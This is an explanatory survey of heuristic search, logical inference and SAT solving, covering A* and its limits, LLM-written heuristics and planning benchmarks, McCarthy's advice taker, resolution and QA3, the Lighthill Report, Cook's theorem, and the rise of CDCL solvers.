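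With an admissible heuristic, A* always returns a lowest-cost path if one exists, provided that each node has finitely many successors and every step costs at least some fixed positive amount. To see why, suppose A* is about to stop at a goal whose cost is higher than that of the lowest-cost path. That path contains an open node n that A* has already reached at the lowest possible cost. Because h(n) doesn't overestimate the remaining cost, f(n) is at most the cost of the lowest-cost path, so it is lower than the goal's f. A* always picks the open node with the lowest f, so it would have picked n instead of the goal.

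*Consistency*, a stronger condition, requires that h be zero at every goal and that no step lower h by more than that step's cost. Adding up the steps along any path to a goal shows that a consistent heuristic is also admissible.

An admissible heuristic isn't always consistent. If we restore h(A) to 3 and lower h(B) to 0, the heuristic is still admissible, but it isn't consistent, because it falls by 3 on a step from A to B that costs only 2. A and B then tie at f = 4. If A* picks B first, it later finds the cheaper path to B through A and has to expand B again. It still finds the path of cost 4, but after four expansions instead of three. With a consistent heuristic, A* never needs to expand a node more than once.

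The inventors also proved that A* expands the fewest nodes of any algorithm that guarantees a shortest path and has no more information about the problem, provided the heuristic is consistent and no two nodes tie. Every such algorithm must expand every node that A* expands, because if it skipped one, it could not rule out a shorter path through that node. When nodes do tie, A* can expand a few more than an algorithm that happens to break the ties better.

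This theorem is about the number of nodes expanded, which may not track running time. The inventors of A* noted that calculating a straight-line distance requires a square root, while (x + y)/2, where x and y are the horizontal and vertical distances, takes less computation and is still admissible. They also suggested using x + y when a good path is enough. It can overestimate the distance, so A* is no longer guaranteed to find the shortest path, but the search often expands fewer nodes.

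The theorem also assumes that a program handles states one at a time. Some planners store whole sets of states in compact diagrams, and a smaller set can need a larger diagram. *When Perfect Is Not Good Enough* (Speck, Geißer and Mattmüller, 2020) proves that for such planners even a perfect heuristic can increase the work exponentially.

### The 15-puzzle, Rubik's Cube and road maps

A* keeps every node it has reached, so it often runs out of memory before it runs out of time. Korf's 1985 program for the 15-puzzle avoided this with a variant called iterative-deepening A*, or IDA*. IDA* follows one path at a time and abandons it when f exceeds a limit. The first limit is the heuristic value of the starting position. If the search fails, the program starts again with the limit raised to the lowest f that exceeded the old one. It stores only the current path, which for the 15-puzzle is at most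 80 moves long.

Starting again adds little work. In the 15-puzzle, each move changes the Manhattan distance by one, so the limit rises by two with each pass. With a branching factor of about 2.13, each pass examines roughly 4.5 times as many nodes as the one before, and all the earlier passes together examine less than 30% as many nodes as the last.

In *Cost-Based Heuristic Search is Sensitive to the Ratio of Operator Costs* (2011), Wilt and Ruml ran ordinary A* on Korf's 100 puzzles. It failed on 21 of them even with 8 gigabytes of memory, although IDA* had solved all 100 about 25 years earlier.

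Larger puzzles needed better heuristics. Joseph Culberson and Jonathan Schaeffer introduced *pattern databases*, which are tables of exact solutions to a simplified problem. For a sliding-tile puzzle, for example, a program can ignore the identity of all but seven tiles and search backwards from the goal to find the fewest moves each arrangement of those seven needs. It then looks up these numbers while solving the full puzzle. They can't be overestimates, because any solution to the full puzzle also has to put those seven tiles in place.

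In 1997 Korf combined IDA* with pattern databases to find the first optimal solutions to randomly scrambled Rubik's Cubes. The cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 states. Its eight corner pieces have only 88,179,840 arrangements, few enough to store in a table, which Korf used together with two others for the edge pieces. The median solution for ten random cubes was 18 moves.

A* is also used well beyond puzzles. Nilsson reports in the collection by Kuipers and colleagues that the Mars rover Curiosity uses a descendant called Field D*, that game developers rely on A* to move characters, and that most map programs use some elaboration of it. For practical travel routing, though, another version of the encyclopedia article *A* search algorithm* says that methods that process the map in advance generally outperform A*. The two accounts partly overlap, since Nilsson's elaborations include storing routes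 to avoid recomputing them.

### Why a nearly perfect heuristic may not be enough

A better heuristic usually means a smaller search, but even an almost perfect heuristic does not guarantee an easy one. An early theorem by Ira Pohl showed that if the heuristic's error never exceeds a constant, the number of expansions A* needs grows only linearly with the length of the solution. Pohl assumed a single goal state and only one path to each state. Helmert and Röger (2007), in *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, proved that the result can fail badly without those assumptions.

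Their clearest case is GRIPPER, a standard test problem for planners in which a robot with two arms has to carry n balls from one room to another. The solution is obvious to a person. The robot should carry two balls at a time until it has moved them all. With 16 balls, this takes eight trips and 47 actions, counting each pick-up, drop and move between rooms.

Helmert and Röger supposed that A* had a heuristic that was exactly c too low, or zero where subtracting c from the true value would give a negative number. They counted the nodes that A* would have to expand before it could stop.

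| Balls | Shortest plan | Expansions, error of 1 | Expansions, error of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 actions | 125 | 246 |
| 8 | 23 actions | 5,885 | 11,758 |
| 16 | 47 actions | 5,046,269 | 10,092,510 |

The last figure is almost the entire state space of 10,092,544 states. The largest task in the standard set has 42 balls and, by the same formula, would require about 2 × 10^15 expansions with an error of just 1.

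The explosion happens because the robot can carry the balls in any order. Halfway through an optimal plan, any eight of the 16 balls may be in the second room. Each set of eight is a separate state on an optimal plan, and its cost so far plus its true remaining cost is 47. If the heuristic is 1 too low, each of these states has an f of 46. A* must expand them all before it can stop at a goal of cost 47, because any of them might lead to a 46-action plan. With a perfect heuristic they would all have an f of 47, and an A* that broke ties well could go almost straight to the goal.

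A person avoids this by noticing that the balls are interchangeable. Then the only things that matter are the number of balls in each room, the robot's position and which of its arms are full. That leaves 8n states, or 128 for 16 balls. Helmert and Röger point out that a program that detects such symmetries could solve arbitrarily large GRIPPER tasks quickly. The theorem that A* expands the fewest nodes still holds, because such a program uses information that A* lacks, namely that the balls are interchangeable.

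They proved similar results for a lift that collects passengers and for stacking blocks. These are worst-case results for particular families of tasks. Their measurements on benchmark tasks confirmed the explosion for GRIPPER and the lift, but were less conclusive for block-stacking and package delivery.

Heuristic errors can do even more damage when some steps have much lower costs than others. Wilt and Ruml tested A* on a 15-puzzle with two pairs of tiles swapped, which takes 28 moves to solve. A* solved it after expanding 76,599 nodes. When the cost of moving a tile was the number printed on it, A* expanded 482,948 nodes. When the cost was the square of that number, A* ran out of memory after expanding about 3.6 million. Solving the puzzle requires moving tile 14 or 15 out of the way, which has a high cost that the heuristic doesn't account for. A* explores enormous numbers of low-cost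 moves with the other tiles before it gets to that move.

### What the inventors expected

Before A* can run, someone must supply the states, the steps and their costs, a goal test and a heuristic. Its inventors wrote that defining steps and costs that realistically reflect a problem was beyond the scope of their discussion, and that the investigator's first responsibility is to make sure the model is adequate. A*'s guarantee applies to the model, so it is only as good as the model. If a map doesn't show that a door is locked, for example, A* may return the shortest route through that door.

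In "A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths" (1968), Hart, Nilsson and Raphael presented A* as a way to find minimum-cost paths, and listed problems such as routing telephone calls, laying out circuit boards and proving theorems by machine. Their broadest suggestion, made in a footnote, was that many of the problems studied in heuristic programming could be represented as the kind of graph A* searches, and that this could clarify what heuristics do. The paper contains no forecast of general intelligence. When Hart explained the star in the name, he claimed only that A* would be better than other algorithms.

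The larger hopes were for Shakey. Hart judges that by 1972, when funding ended, the robot project had produced solid technical results but had fallen short of its initial aims, some of which took decades to reach. The project aimed to combine many abilities in one machine, which is much less than promising human-level intelligence. Grander language came from elsewhere, such as *Life* magazine, which according to SRI's *Shakey the Robot* called Shakey the "first electronic person" in 1970.

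### Heuristics written by language models

For decades, a planner's heuristic came either from an expert on the problem or from a general formula that worked on any problem but often gave weak guidance. LLMs can now write heuristics too. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave an LLM a STRIPS-style description of a family of tasks and asked it for a heuristic written in Python. They requested 25 for each family, tested them all on training tasks and kept the best.

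A planner using heuristics from DeepSeek R1 solved 373 of 720 new tasks. The same planner solved 243 with FF, a standard general-purpose heuristic that estimates the remaining cost by solving an easier version of the task, in which actions never make a fact false. A much faster C++ planner solved 324 with its best general-purpose heuristic. Generating all 200 R1 heuristics cost about six dollars.

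These programs used greedy search instead of A*. Greedy search follows the heuristic alone and ignores the cost so far, much as Nilsson's first proposal for Shakey did. The heuristics could therefore overestimate, and the plans were not guaranteed to be the shortest. Gestrin and Seipp (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, also used greedy search. They had LLMs repeatedly rewrite general-purpose heuristics, and the best of these solved more tasks in unfamiliar families than the strongest hand-made heuristic they tested. Results for other kinds of planning are more mixed. In *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026), which used a planner that breaks large tasks into smaller ones, the LLM heuristics clearly beat a standard one in one family of tasks and lost to it in two others.

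Optimal planning is harder because testing can't establish that a heuristic is admissible. A heuristic might pass a thousand tests and still overestimate in some larger task. In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) addressed this by having an LLM write each heuristic with a proof that it is consistent. The proof assistant Lean then checked the proof.

One of the heuristics, for a lift, counts two actions for each waiting passenger (boarding and leaving), one for each passenger already aboard, and one for each floor, besides the current one, that the lift still has to visit. A move can reach only one of those floors, and boarding or leaving lowers the passengers' part of the total by one. No action therefore lowers the total by more than its own cost of one, as consistency requires.

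Pereira and colleagues tested the system on 1,170 tasks from 13 families, including three they had kept unpublished so that the LLM couldn't have seen them in training. A* with the LLM's heuristics solved 348 tasks within five minutes each. Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, solved 272. More than half of the net advantage came from a single family, in which the LLM's heuristic detected unsolvable states. Scorpion did better in five of the 13 families. The LLM worked for about 70 minutes on each family, at an average cost of $17.30.

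Even so, more than two-thirds of the tasks went unsolved. The lift tasks show how much of the difficulty comes from requiring the shortest plan, as Helmert and Röger's theorem would suggest. LeanPlan solved 37 of 90 and Scorpion 40, whereas greedy search with DeepSeek R1's heuristic had solved all 90, although with a longer time limit.

### Language models against planners

LLMs can also produce plans directly, without a separate search program, though early models were very bad at this. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, since updated with newer models) tested LLMs and planners on the same 360 newly generated tasks. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-5 solved 205, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026, solved 245. The planner Scorpion Maidu, a winner of the 2023 International Planning Competition, solved 234. The LLMs had no tools,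 and the planners had 30 minutes per task.

Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every meaningful name in the tasks with a random string. This makes no difference to a planner, but it removes any hints an LLM could get from the names.

| Family (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 |
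| Floortile (painting floors) | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (collecting samples) | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 |

The totals were close, but the results differed widely between families. Gemini did best where a solution repeats the same pattern of actions, as in Childsnack and Spanner, and trailed well behind in Rovers and Sokoban. It solved only 14 fewer tasks when the names were scrambled. In four families, its written reasoning showed that it often recognised the puzzle anyway, so memory may have helped there. But in the four families it never recognised, it solved just seven fewer tasks in total.

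Gemini, a general-purpose system, matched specialised planning programs without anyone supplying a heuristic. But the planners ran on one processor core and often finished within seconds, while the LLMs needed clusters of specialised chips.

The comparison also accepted any valid plan, however long. Corrêa and colleagues report that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be the shortest possible. A program can easily check that a plan works by carrying out the steps and seeing whether they reach the goal. Showing that no shorter plan exists requires ruling out all the alternatives, which an LLM's answer doesn't do by itself.

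## Did the combinatorial explosion rule out a general reasoning program?

GPS and A* needed someone to define every new problem. The computer scientist John McCarthy, then at MIT, wanted a program that could work out for itself what to do from statements people gave it in formal logic. He presented this idea, the *advice taker*, at a symposium in Teddington, England, which McCarthy and Minsky date to 24–27 November 1958. If a single method of inference could draw conclusions from any set of facts, people could extend a program to a new subject just by giving it the facts.

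### The advice taker

In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1960) wrote that his ultimate objective was to make programs that "learn from their experience as effectively as humans do". He thought a program had to be capable of being told something before it could learn it, so he first proposed a program that could be told things, the advice taker. The Logic Theorist's programmers had built its heuristics into the program. The advice taker would instead store heuristics as statements, like any other fact, so that a user could improve its behaviour without knowing how it worked inside.

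His example was a person sitting at a desk at home who wants to get to the airport. Some premises were facts, such as that the desk and the car are at home, and that home and the airport are in the same county. Others were rules, such as that a person can walk between two places at home, and can drive between two places in the county after getting to the car. From 16 such premises, the program was supposed to deduce that the person should first walk to the car.

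McCarthy saw that applying the program's deduction routine to everything in its memory would take too long. The program first had to choose the 16 premises, and he wrote that its intelligence, if any, would lie in that choice. He tentatively planned to file facts under headings, so that a goal of the form "I want to be at x" would lead the program to the rules about travel. He had not yet started programming it.

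At the symposium, Bar-Hillel, the linguist who doubted that a computer could understand "The box was in the pen", said the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He asked how a machine with countless millions of facts would find the relevant ones. He also doubted that the conclusion followed, because a taxi might be cheaper and the right choice depended on when the flight left, which the premises didn't mention. McCarthy replied that he had meant the example only to show the kind of reasoning. He believed that the conceptual difficulties already arose at this simple level, and that researchers could easily make the model more complex once they had solved them.

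### Resolution on three clauses

The advice taker needed a general method of inference that a computer could carry out efficiently. Robinson offered one in *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle* (1965). Logicians had traditionally kept each step of a proof small enough for a person to grasp at once. Robinson argued that a computer doesn't need such small steps, and devised a single rule, *resolution*, that takes larger steps and could replace all the usual rules.

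Resolution works on *clauses*, which are lists of statements joined by "or". If one clause contains a statement and another contains its negation, the program cancels the two and joins the rest into a new clause. For example, it derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". If the statements contain variables, the program first looks for the most general substitution that makes them match, a procedure called *unification*.

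To prove a statement, the program adds the statement's denial to the known facts and looks for a contradiction. It has found one when everything cancels out, leaving the empty clause. Cordell Green of SRI gives a short example in *Theorem-Proving by Resolution as a Basis for Question-Answering Systems*. The program is given the facts that Smith is a man and that every man is an animal, and is asked whether anything is an animal.

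| Clause | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1. not ANIMAL(y) | The denial: nothing is an animal |
| 2. not MAN(x) or ANIMAL(x) | Known fact: every man is an animal |
| 3. MAN(Smith) | Known fact |
| 4. not MAN(x) | Clauses 1 and 2, with x in place of y |
| 5. The empty clause | Clauses 3 and 4, with Smith in place of x |

The denial has led to a contradiction, so something is an animal. Green's program also kept track of what it had substituted for y, so it could answer "Smith" and not just "yes".

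Robinson proved that resolution is *complete* for first-order logic, the standard logic of objects, properties and relations. If a set of clauses contains a contradiction, carrying out every possible resolution step will eventually produce the empty clause. Resolution also needed far fewer steps than earlier methods, which replaced the variables with specific terms and then tested the results. In one of Robinson's examples, such a method would have to generate more than 10^60 terms to find a contradiction between two clauses that resolution finds in one step.

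### What QA3 could do

Green's program, QA3, accepted facts and questions in first-order logic and answered by resolution. Green wrote that one could also call such a system an advice taker. An earlier question-answering program, SIR, used a separate subroutine for each kind of question, so adding a new relation usually meant changing code throughout the program. Green typed all of SIR's facts into QA3 in two hours, and QA3 then answered essentially all the questions SIR could answer. It also solved the puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river.

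*Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (Green, 1969) extended the method to plans. Each fact about a changing world gets an extra term for the state in which it holds, and each action becomes a function that turns one state into another. Suppose an object is at b, and a robot can push it from b to c and from c to d. The user asks whether there is a state in which the object is at d. In proving that there is, QA3 constructs an expression for that state, which serves as the plan. The expression amounts to "the result of pushing from c to d after pushing from b to c".

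QA3 could write very small programs in the same way. Green defined what it means for a pair of numbers to be in order and asked whether every pair has an ordered version. The proof produced a program that returns the pair unchanged if the first number is smaller and otherwise swaps them. Because the program came from a proof, it was guaranteed to meet the definition. Question answering, planning and programming had all become the same task, which made the logical approach look like a route to a general system.

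### Why the clauses swamp the prover

Completeness guarantees that a proof will turn up eventually, but sets no limit on how long that takes. Robinson called the raw procedure "very inefficient". It resolves every pair of clauses, adds the results to the set and starts again. If it starts with 10 clauses and every pair yields one new clause, the set grows to 55 clauses after the first round, 1,495 after the second, about 1.1 million after the third and more than 600 billion after the fourth. Most real pairs yield nothing, so the growth is usually slower, but every irrelevant fact in memory can add more clauses. QA3 typically had room for a few hundred clauses during a proof.

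Sometimes the process never ends. Robinson gave the example of two clauses, one stating that 0 is a number and the other that if x is a number, so is the number after x. Resolution derives that 1 is a number, then 2, and so on forever. Robinson had a rule that removes this pair, since nothing in the set can contradict them. But the logician Alonzo Church had proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide every case in first-order logic. If a prover has run for a week without finding a proof, it may still find one, or no proof may exist.

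Robinson and Green both added ways to control the search. Green's QA3 started from the denial of the question and fetched facts from memory only when they could resolve with a clause already in use. It also deleted any clause that a more general one made redundant. This worked well for short proofs. Green reports that on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with three discs, QA3 generated 98 clauses, discarded 73 as redundant and used 13 of the remaining 25 in its proof.

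But that result depended on a careful choice of axioms. Several people had written axioms for the same puzzle, and many of their versions produced no solution. Green warned that the puzzle could be much harder with four discs. One remedy was to have QA3 solve the three-disc puzzle first and store the solution, but Green acknowledged that this could count as cheating because a person would be choosing the subproblem.

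Planning also raised what McCarthy had named the *frame problem*. An axiom for where a pushed box ends up does not determine where the other boxes are. Green therefore needed another axiom, that the other objects stay where they are, and QA3 had to apply it to each of them after each action. In a room with 20 objects, tracking them all through ten pushes takes 190 extra deductions just to establish that the unpushed objects have not moved. STRIPS, the planner that SRI wrote for Shakey, avoided these deductions by keeping every fact that was not on an action's delete list.

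Green concluded that harder problems might require search heuristics specific to the subject, or "advice". This was a substantial concession, because the method's appeal was that one procedure worked for every subject.

### Lighthill's three categories

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked Sir James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI. Lighthill was an applied mathematician at Cambridge, best known for work on fluid dynamics. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and the Council published his review with replies by four other scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill divided the field into three categories and made a forecast for each over the next 25 years.

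| Category | What it covered | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A: Advanced Automation | Machines for specific jobs, such as reading print, proving theorems or identifying chemicals | Substantial progress in some areas, as the work becomes more specialised and moves closer to its users |
| B: Building Robots | Programs that imitate human abilities in a small world, such as a chessboard or a table of blocks | More disappointment, followed by a loss of prestige and funding |
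| C: Computer-based studies of the central nervous system | Models of how brains and minds work | Substantial progress, in close contact with psychology and neurobiology |

Lighthill regarded category B as a bridge between the other two categories, and he thought it was failing. He expected AI to break up without it, with the useful parts of AI joining neighbouring fields.

Lighthill identified one general cause of the field's disappointments, a "failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion". Because of this explosion, a method that copes with a table of blocks would fail on a much larger knowledge base. Theorem proving was one of his main examples. Researchers in the 1950s and early 1960s had hoped to turn the completeness theorems of logic into working programs, but the explosion had quickly cancelled out the benefit of faster computers.

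Lighthill thought programs succeeded only when the people who wrote them put in a great deal of human knowledge about the problem. He considered this a serious setback for the more ambitious versions of AI, because it meant the intelligence came from people. He wrote that a general-purpose problem solver "seems as remote as ever". He reported that people who studied the work generally thought it unrealistic to expect, before 2000, a highly general system that could learn and handle a large knowledge base. He declined to speculate beyond that date.

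### The replies

McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, objected that the three categories left out AI's main scientific activity, which was studying how information and problem solving are structured, whether the solver is a person, an animal or a machine. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, made a similar point in the Council's volume and proposed that B should stand for basic research. Donald Michie, who had founded the AI group at Edinburgh, compared experimental robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories of aerodynamics and don't judge as aircraft.

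These replies were right about the classification. Lighthill judged B by what it contributed to A and C, so he never considered whether general principles of intelligence were worth looking for in their own right. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who agreed with most of Lighthill's conclusions, raised the same issue, pointing out that the theorem behind A* was a general principle about heuristics, though he didn't expect researchers to find many more.

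McCarthy replied that AI researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion "from the beginning", and that a heuristic is by definition a device for reducing it. The record supports him, since his own 1958 paper warned against reasoning from everything at once, and Minsky, Newell and Simon had all treated the explosion as the central difficulty of search. But McCarthy admitted that some people had been "briefly over-optimistic" about general-purpose heuristics for theorem proving.

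Lighthill also misunderstood heuristics. He wrote that a program searching a graph needs a stored human estimate of how close each node is to the goal, but a program can calculate the estimate itself, as with the Manhattan distance and, later, pattern databases. Sutherland replied that finding out how to express and use heuristics is valuable science whoever supplies them, but he conceded that nobody yet knew how to make a program create its own.

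The main disagreement was about scale. Lighthill expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat any general system with a large knowledge base, even one with good heuristics. Sutherland called this "almost an act of faith", since nobody could know in 1972 how far heuristics would go. Sutherland's view fit the evidence at the time better, because Lighthill had shown only that existing methods didn't scale up, not that no method could.

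His forecasts were sounder than this argument. No general-purpose reasoner appeared before 2000, and practical AI did become more specialised. His forecasts about particular tasks were less accurate. He described handwriting recognition as "completely out of reach", but banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques by the late 1990s. Neural network research fell into category C, and he valued it for its potential contribution to the study of the brain. The general systems of the 2020s grew out of that kind of work, not out of category B.

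Michie complained that Lighthill had not asked leading American researchers for their opinions, although the United States supported at least twenty times as much AI research as Britain. The procedural criticism was fair, but the Americans might not have changed the verdict much. McCarthy, for example, called AI "only moderately successful" so far. He criticised colleagues who announced that a program had done something new without explaining how, and those who believed that any problem would fit their favourite formalism, such as GPS or a simple version of logic. He still thought one such general formalism would probably prove adequate eventually.

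The Council's volume caused British academics and funders to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade, according to an introduction added to a later edition.

### What Cook's theorem established

In 1971, two years before Lighthill's report, Stephen Cook of the University of Toronto formulated part of the problem mathematically. His paper concerned SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. SAT is much simpler than first-order logic, because a program can always settle the question by trying every truth assignment. Cook asked whether a fast method exists, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the formula's length.

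Cook proved that SAT is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. One such problem is fitting exams into a timetable without clashes. A computer can check a proposed timetable quickly, and Cook showed how to describe that check as a formula. Some variables represent the timetable, and others represent the contents of the computer's memory at each moment. The clauses require the memory's contents at each moment to follow from those at the moment before, and the check to end in success. The formula isn't too long, because the check is short, and it can be made true only if a valid timetable exists. A fast method for SAT would therefore give a fast method for timetabling and every other problem of this kind.

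Problems that have this property, and whose solutions are quick to check, are called *NP-complete*. In 1972 Richard Karp showed that 21 well-known problems, including several in scheduling and packing, are NP-complete. Researchers who had failed to find a fast method for one of these problems now knew that a fast method for any of them would yield fast methods for all the others.

The theorem doesn't rule out a fast method. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question, which Cook's paper made precise but did not answer. Even a proof that none exists would apply only to methods that must work on every formula. Programs could still be fast on most of the formulas people care about, as modern SAT solvers often are, or look for a good solution instead of the best one.

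The worst-case difficulty of NP-complete problems such as timetabling does not rule out general intelligence in a computer. People are generally intelligent, and they can't reliably solve large, arbitrary timetabling problems in their heads either.

### What failed and what remained possible

The case against uniform proof search holds whether or not P equals NP. Dominoes cannot cover a chessboard with two opposite corners missing, and in 2004 Michael Alekhnovich published a proof that the shortest resolution proof of this fact grows exponentially with the size of the board. On a large board, even a perfect heuristic for choosing steps couldn't help, because every resolution proof is too long to write down. Newell and Simon's argument from the colours of the squares takes a few lines for a board of any size, but a prover restricted to resolving the original clauses cannot use it.

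Common-sense reasoning rarely needs long proofs. Green noted that QA3's everyday problems had easy proofs by the standards of mathematics, and McCarthy's airport plan takes only a few steps once someone has collected the premises. The hard part is finding those premises among millions of others, as Bar-Hillel said in 1958. A complete inference rule doesn't help with this, because it applies to every clause that fits and doesn't rank them by usefulness. McCarthy was therefore wrong, for this method, to expect that the model would be easy to enlarge once the small version worked.

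None of this counts against using logic to state facts or check conclusions, or against search with good guidance about what is relevant. QA3 had very little such guidance, and in the early 1970s the only known way to supply more was for people to write it in, one subject at a time, which many researchers began to do. LLMs later acquired this guidance through training, and they readily mention taxis and the time of the flight when asked how to get to the airport.

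## How do SAT solvers solve problems that theory calls hard?

Although SAT is NP-complete, SAT solvers have improved greatly in practice. According to Fichte's university lecture *Modern SAT Solving* (2026), the largest formula at the first SAT solver competition, in 1991, had 215 variables. Solvers now handle formulas with 15 to 20 million variables.

The mathematical guarantees have improved far less. A formula with n variables has 2^n possible assignments, and the best worst-case bound that Fichte lists, from 2010, is about 1.324^n steps. For 250 variables, that is about 3 × 10^30 steps, more than the number of nanoseconds since the big bang.

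### Clauses, propagation and backtracking

A solver takes its formula as a list of clauses, like those in resolution, and an assignment satisfies the formula if it makes at least one item in every clause true. Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues (2023), in *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, a survey of the field, give this example:

- x1 or x2 or x3
- not x1 or not x2 or not x3
- not x1 or x2
- x2 or x3

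Setting x2 to true satisfies the first, third and fourth clauses, and setting x3 to false satisfies the second. The value of x1 doesn't matter.

Clauses can also describe a circuit. Suppose a gate's output x is true exactly when both of its inputs, a and b, are true. The clauses "x or not a or not b", "not x or a" and "not x or b" together express this rule. An engineer can write such clauses for every gate in a chip, add one requiring the chip's answer to be wrong, and use a solver to check whether any input makes the whole formula true.

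Solvers get much of their speed from *unit propagation*. When all but one of the items in a clause are false, the last one has to be true. If a and b are both true, for example, the gate's first clause forces x to be true. That value may force others, so a single guess can settle thousands of variables.

In 1962 Martin Davis, George Logemann and Donald Loveland published a procedure that combines unit propagation with backtracking. It refined an earlier method by Davis and Hilary Putnam, which relied on resolution and could use enormous amounts of memory. The later procedure, now called DPLL after all four researchers, works as follows:

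1. Carry out unit propagation until it forces nothing more.
2. If every clause is satisfied, stop and report the assignment.
3. If some clause has become false, return to the most recent decision whose other value is still untried, and switch it. If there is no such decision, report that the formula is unsatisfiable.
4. Otherwise, choose a variable, give it a value and go back to step 1.

DPLL searches through partial assignments with a branching factor of two. It needs little memory because it stores only its current path, but it keeps no record of why earlier paths failed.

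### Learning from a conflict

Suppose a large formula includes these four clauses:

1. not a or b
2. not a or c
3. not b or not c or d
4. not b or not c or not d

The solver first sets x, a variable that appears elsewhere in the formula, to true. It then sets a to true. Clause 1 forces b to be true, clause 2 forces c and clause 3 forces d. Now everything in clause 4 is false, so the solver has reached a contradiction.

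DPLL switches a to false and continues with x still true. If that fails for some other reason, it switches x to false and searches again from there. It keeps no record that a can never be true, so it may set a to true again and repeat the whole chain. With ten unrelated decisions before a, DPLL could in the worst case reach the same contradiction 1,024 times.

*Conflict-driven clause learning*, or CDCL, works out what caused the contradiction. The solver records which clause forced each value, and resolves backwards from the clause that failed:

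- Clauses 4 and 3 disagree about d. Cancelling it leaves "not b or not c".
- Clause 2 forced c. Resolving with it leaves "not a or not b".
- Clause 1 forced b. Resolving with it leaves "not a".

The solver adds "not a" to the formula as a new clause. The derivation did not involve x, so the solver jumps back past x as well and sets a to false before making any decisions. It can choose x again, but it will never set a to true again.

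Learned clauses usually contain more than one item. If clause 4 had also included "not x", the solver would have learned "not x or not a". It would then have gone back only as far as x, kept x true and set a to false. This clause rules out every assignment in which x and a are both true, so one conflict can remove a large part of the search space.

CDCL uses the same inference rule as QA3, resolution, but applies it only to clauses that took part in an actual failure. Fichte and colleagues explain that a DPLL run corresponds to a resolution proof that has to derive a conclusion again each time it needs it, whereas CDCL can reuse the conclusion as a learned clause. For some formulas, this makes the proof exponentially shorter.

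### GRASP, Chaff and the competitions

João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced the combination of conflict analysis, learning and backjumping in the 1996 solver GRASP. Chaff followed in 2001 and made the approach fast enough for very large formulas. In *A revolution?*, part of a report on that year's SAT competition, Le Berre (2002) wrote that Chaff's designers had aimed from the start at formulas with more than 100,000 variables. Le Berre also wrote that Chaff "makes mistakes, but learns quickly", since its approach was to decide quickly and recover from errors.

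One of Chaff's improvements made unit propagation faster. A clause can't force anything while at least two of its items are not yet false, so Chaff watches two items in each clause and ignores the clause until one of them becomes false. It then looks for another item to watch. The watched items don't need to change when the solver backtracks.

Chaff also introduced a heuristic for choosing variables, called VSIDS. Each variable has a score that rises when the variable appears in a conflict and fades over time, so the solver favors variables from recent conflicts. Modern solvers also restart frequently, dropping all their decisions but keeping the clauses they have learned, and they delete learned clauses that seem unlikely to be useful.

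These solvers proved effective at *bounded model checking*, which means determining whether a system such as a chip can reach a faulty state within a fixed number of steps. The formulas had tens of thousands of variables, and Fichte and colleagues report that the new solvers were up to a hundred times faster on them than any other approach.

In 2011 Katebi, Sakallah and Marques-Silva switched off the main features of a SAT solver one at a time to measure what each contributes. Fichte reproduces the results.

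| Version of the solver | Cases solved |
|---|---|
| All features on | 9,068 |
| Without restarts | 8,653 |
| Without watched items | 8,409 |
| With an older heuristic instead of VSIDS | 6,932 |
| Without clause learning | 4,837 |

Learning mattered most by a wide margin, and choosing variables well came second.

Annual competitions, held since 2002, helped spread the improvements. In the first year, only four of the 19 entrants used CDCL, and many solvers crashed on large formulas. MiniSat, a short, readable solver with public code, did best in 2005, and other researchers built on it for years. *Fueling the SAT Revolution* (Biere, 2021) compared winners from 2002 to 2020 on the 2020 competition's formulas. The 2020 winner, Kissat, came first, the 2002 winner came last, and the others ranked mostly from newest to oldest.

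### The Time Leap Challenge

Computers also became much faster over this period. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) separated the effect of faster hardware from that of better solvers by comparing old solvers on new hardware with new solvers on old hardware. The old computer was a 1999 Pentium III at 467 MHz, and the new one was a 2019 server at up to 3 GHz. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 formulas.

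| Solver | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| GRASP (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff, a version of Chaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

On average, the new solvers solved 94 formulas on the old computer, and the old solvers solved 80 on the new one. But if we count every formula that at least one solver on a team solved, both teams solved 124. The researchers declared no clear winner and concluded that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware. The 2023 survey, which all three co-wrote, goes further than the experiment supports when it states that algorithmic progress "dominates".

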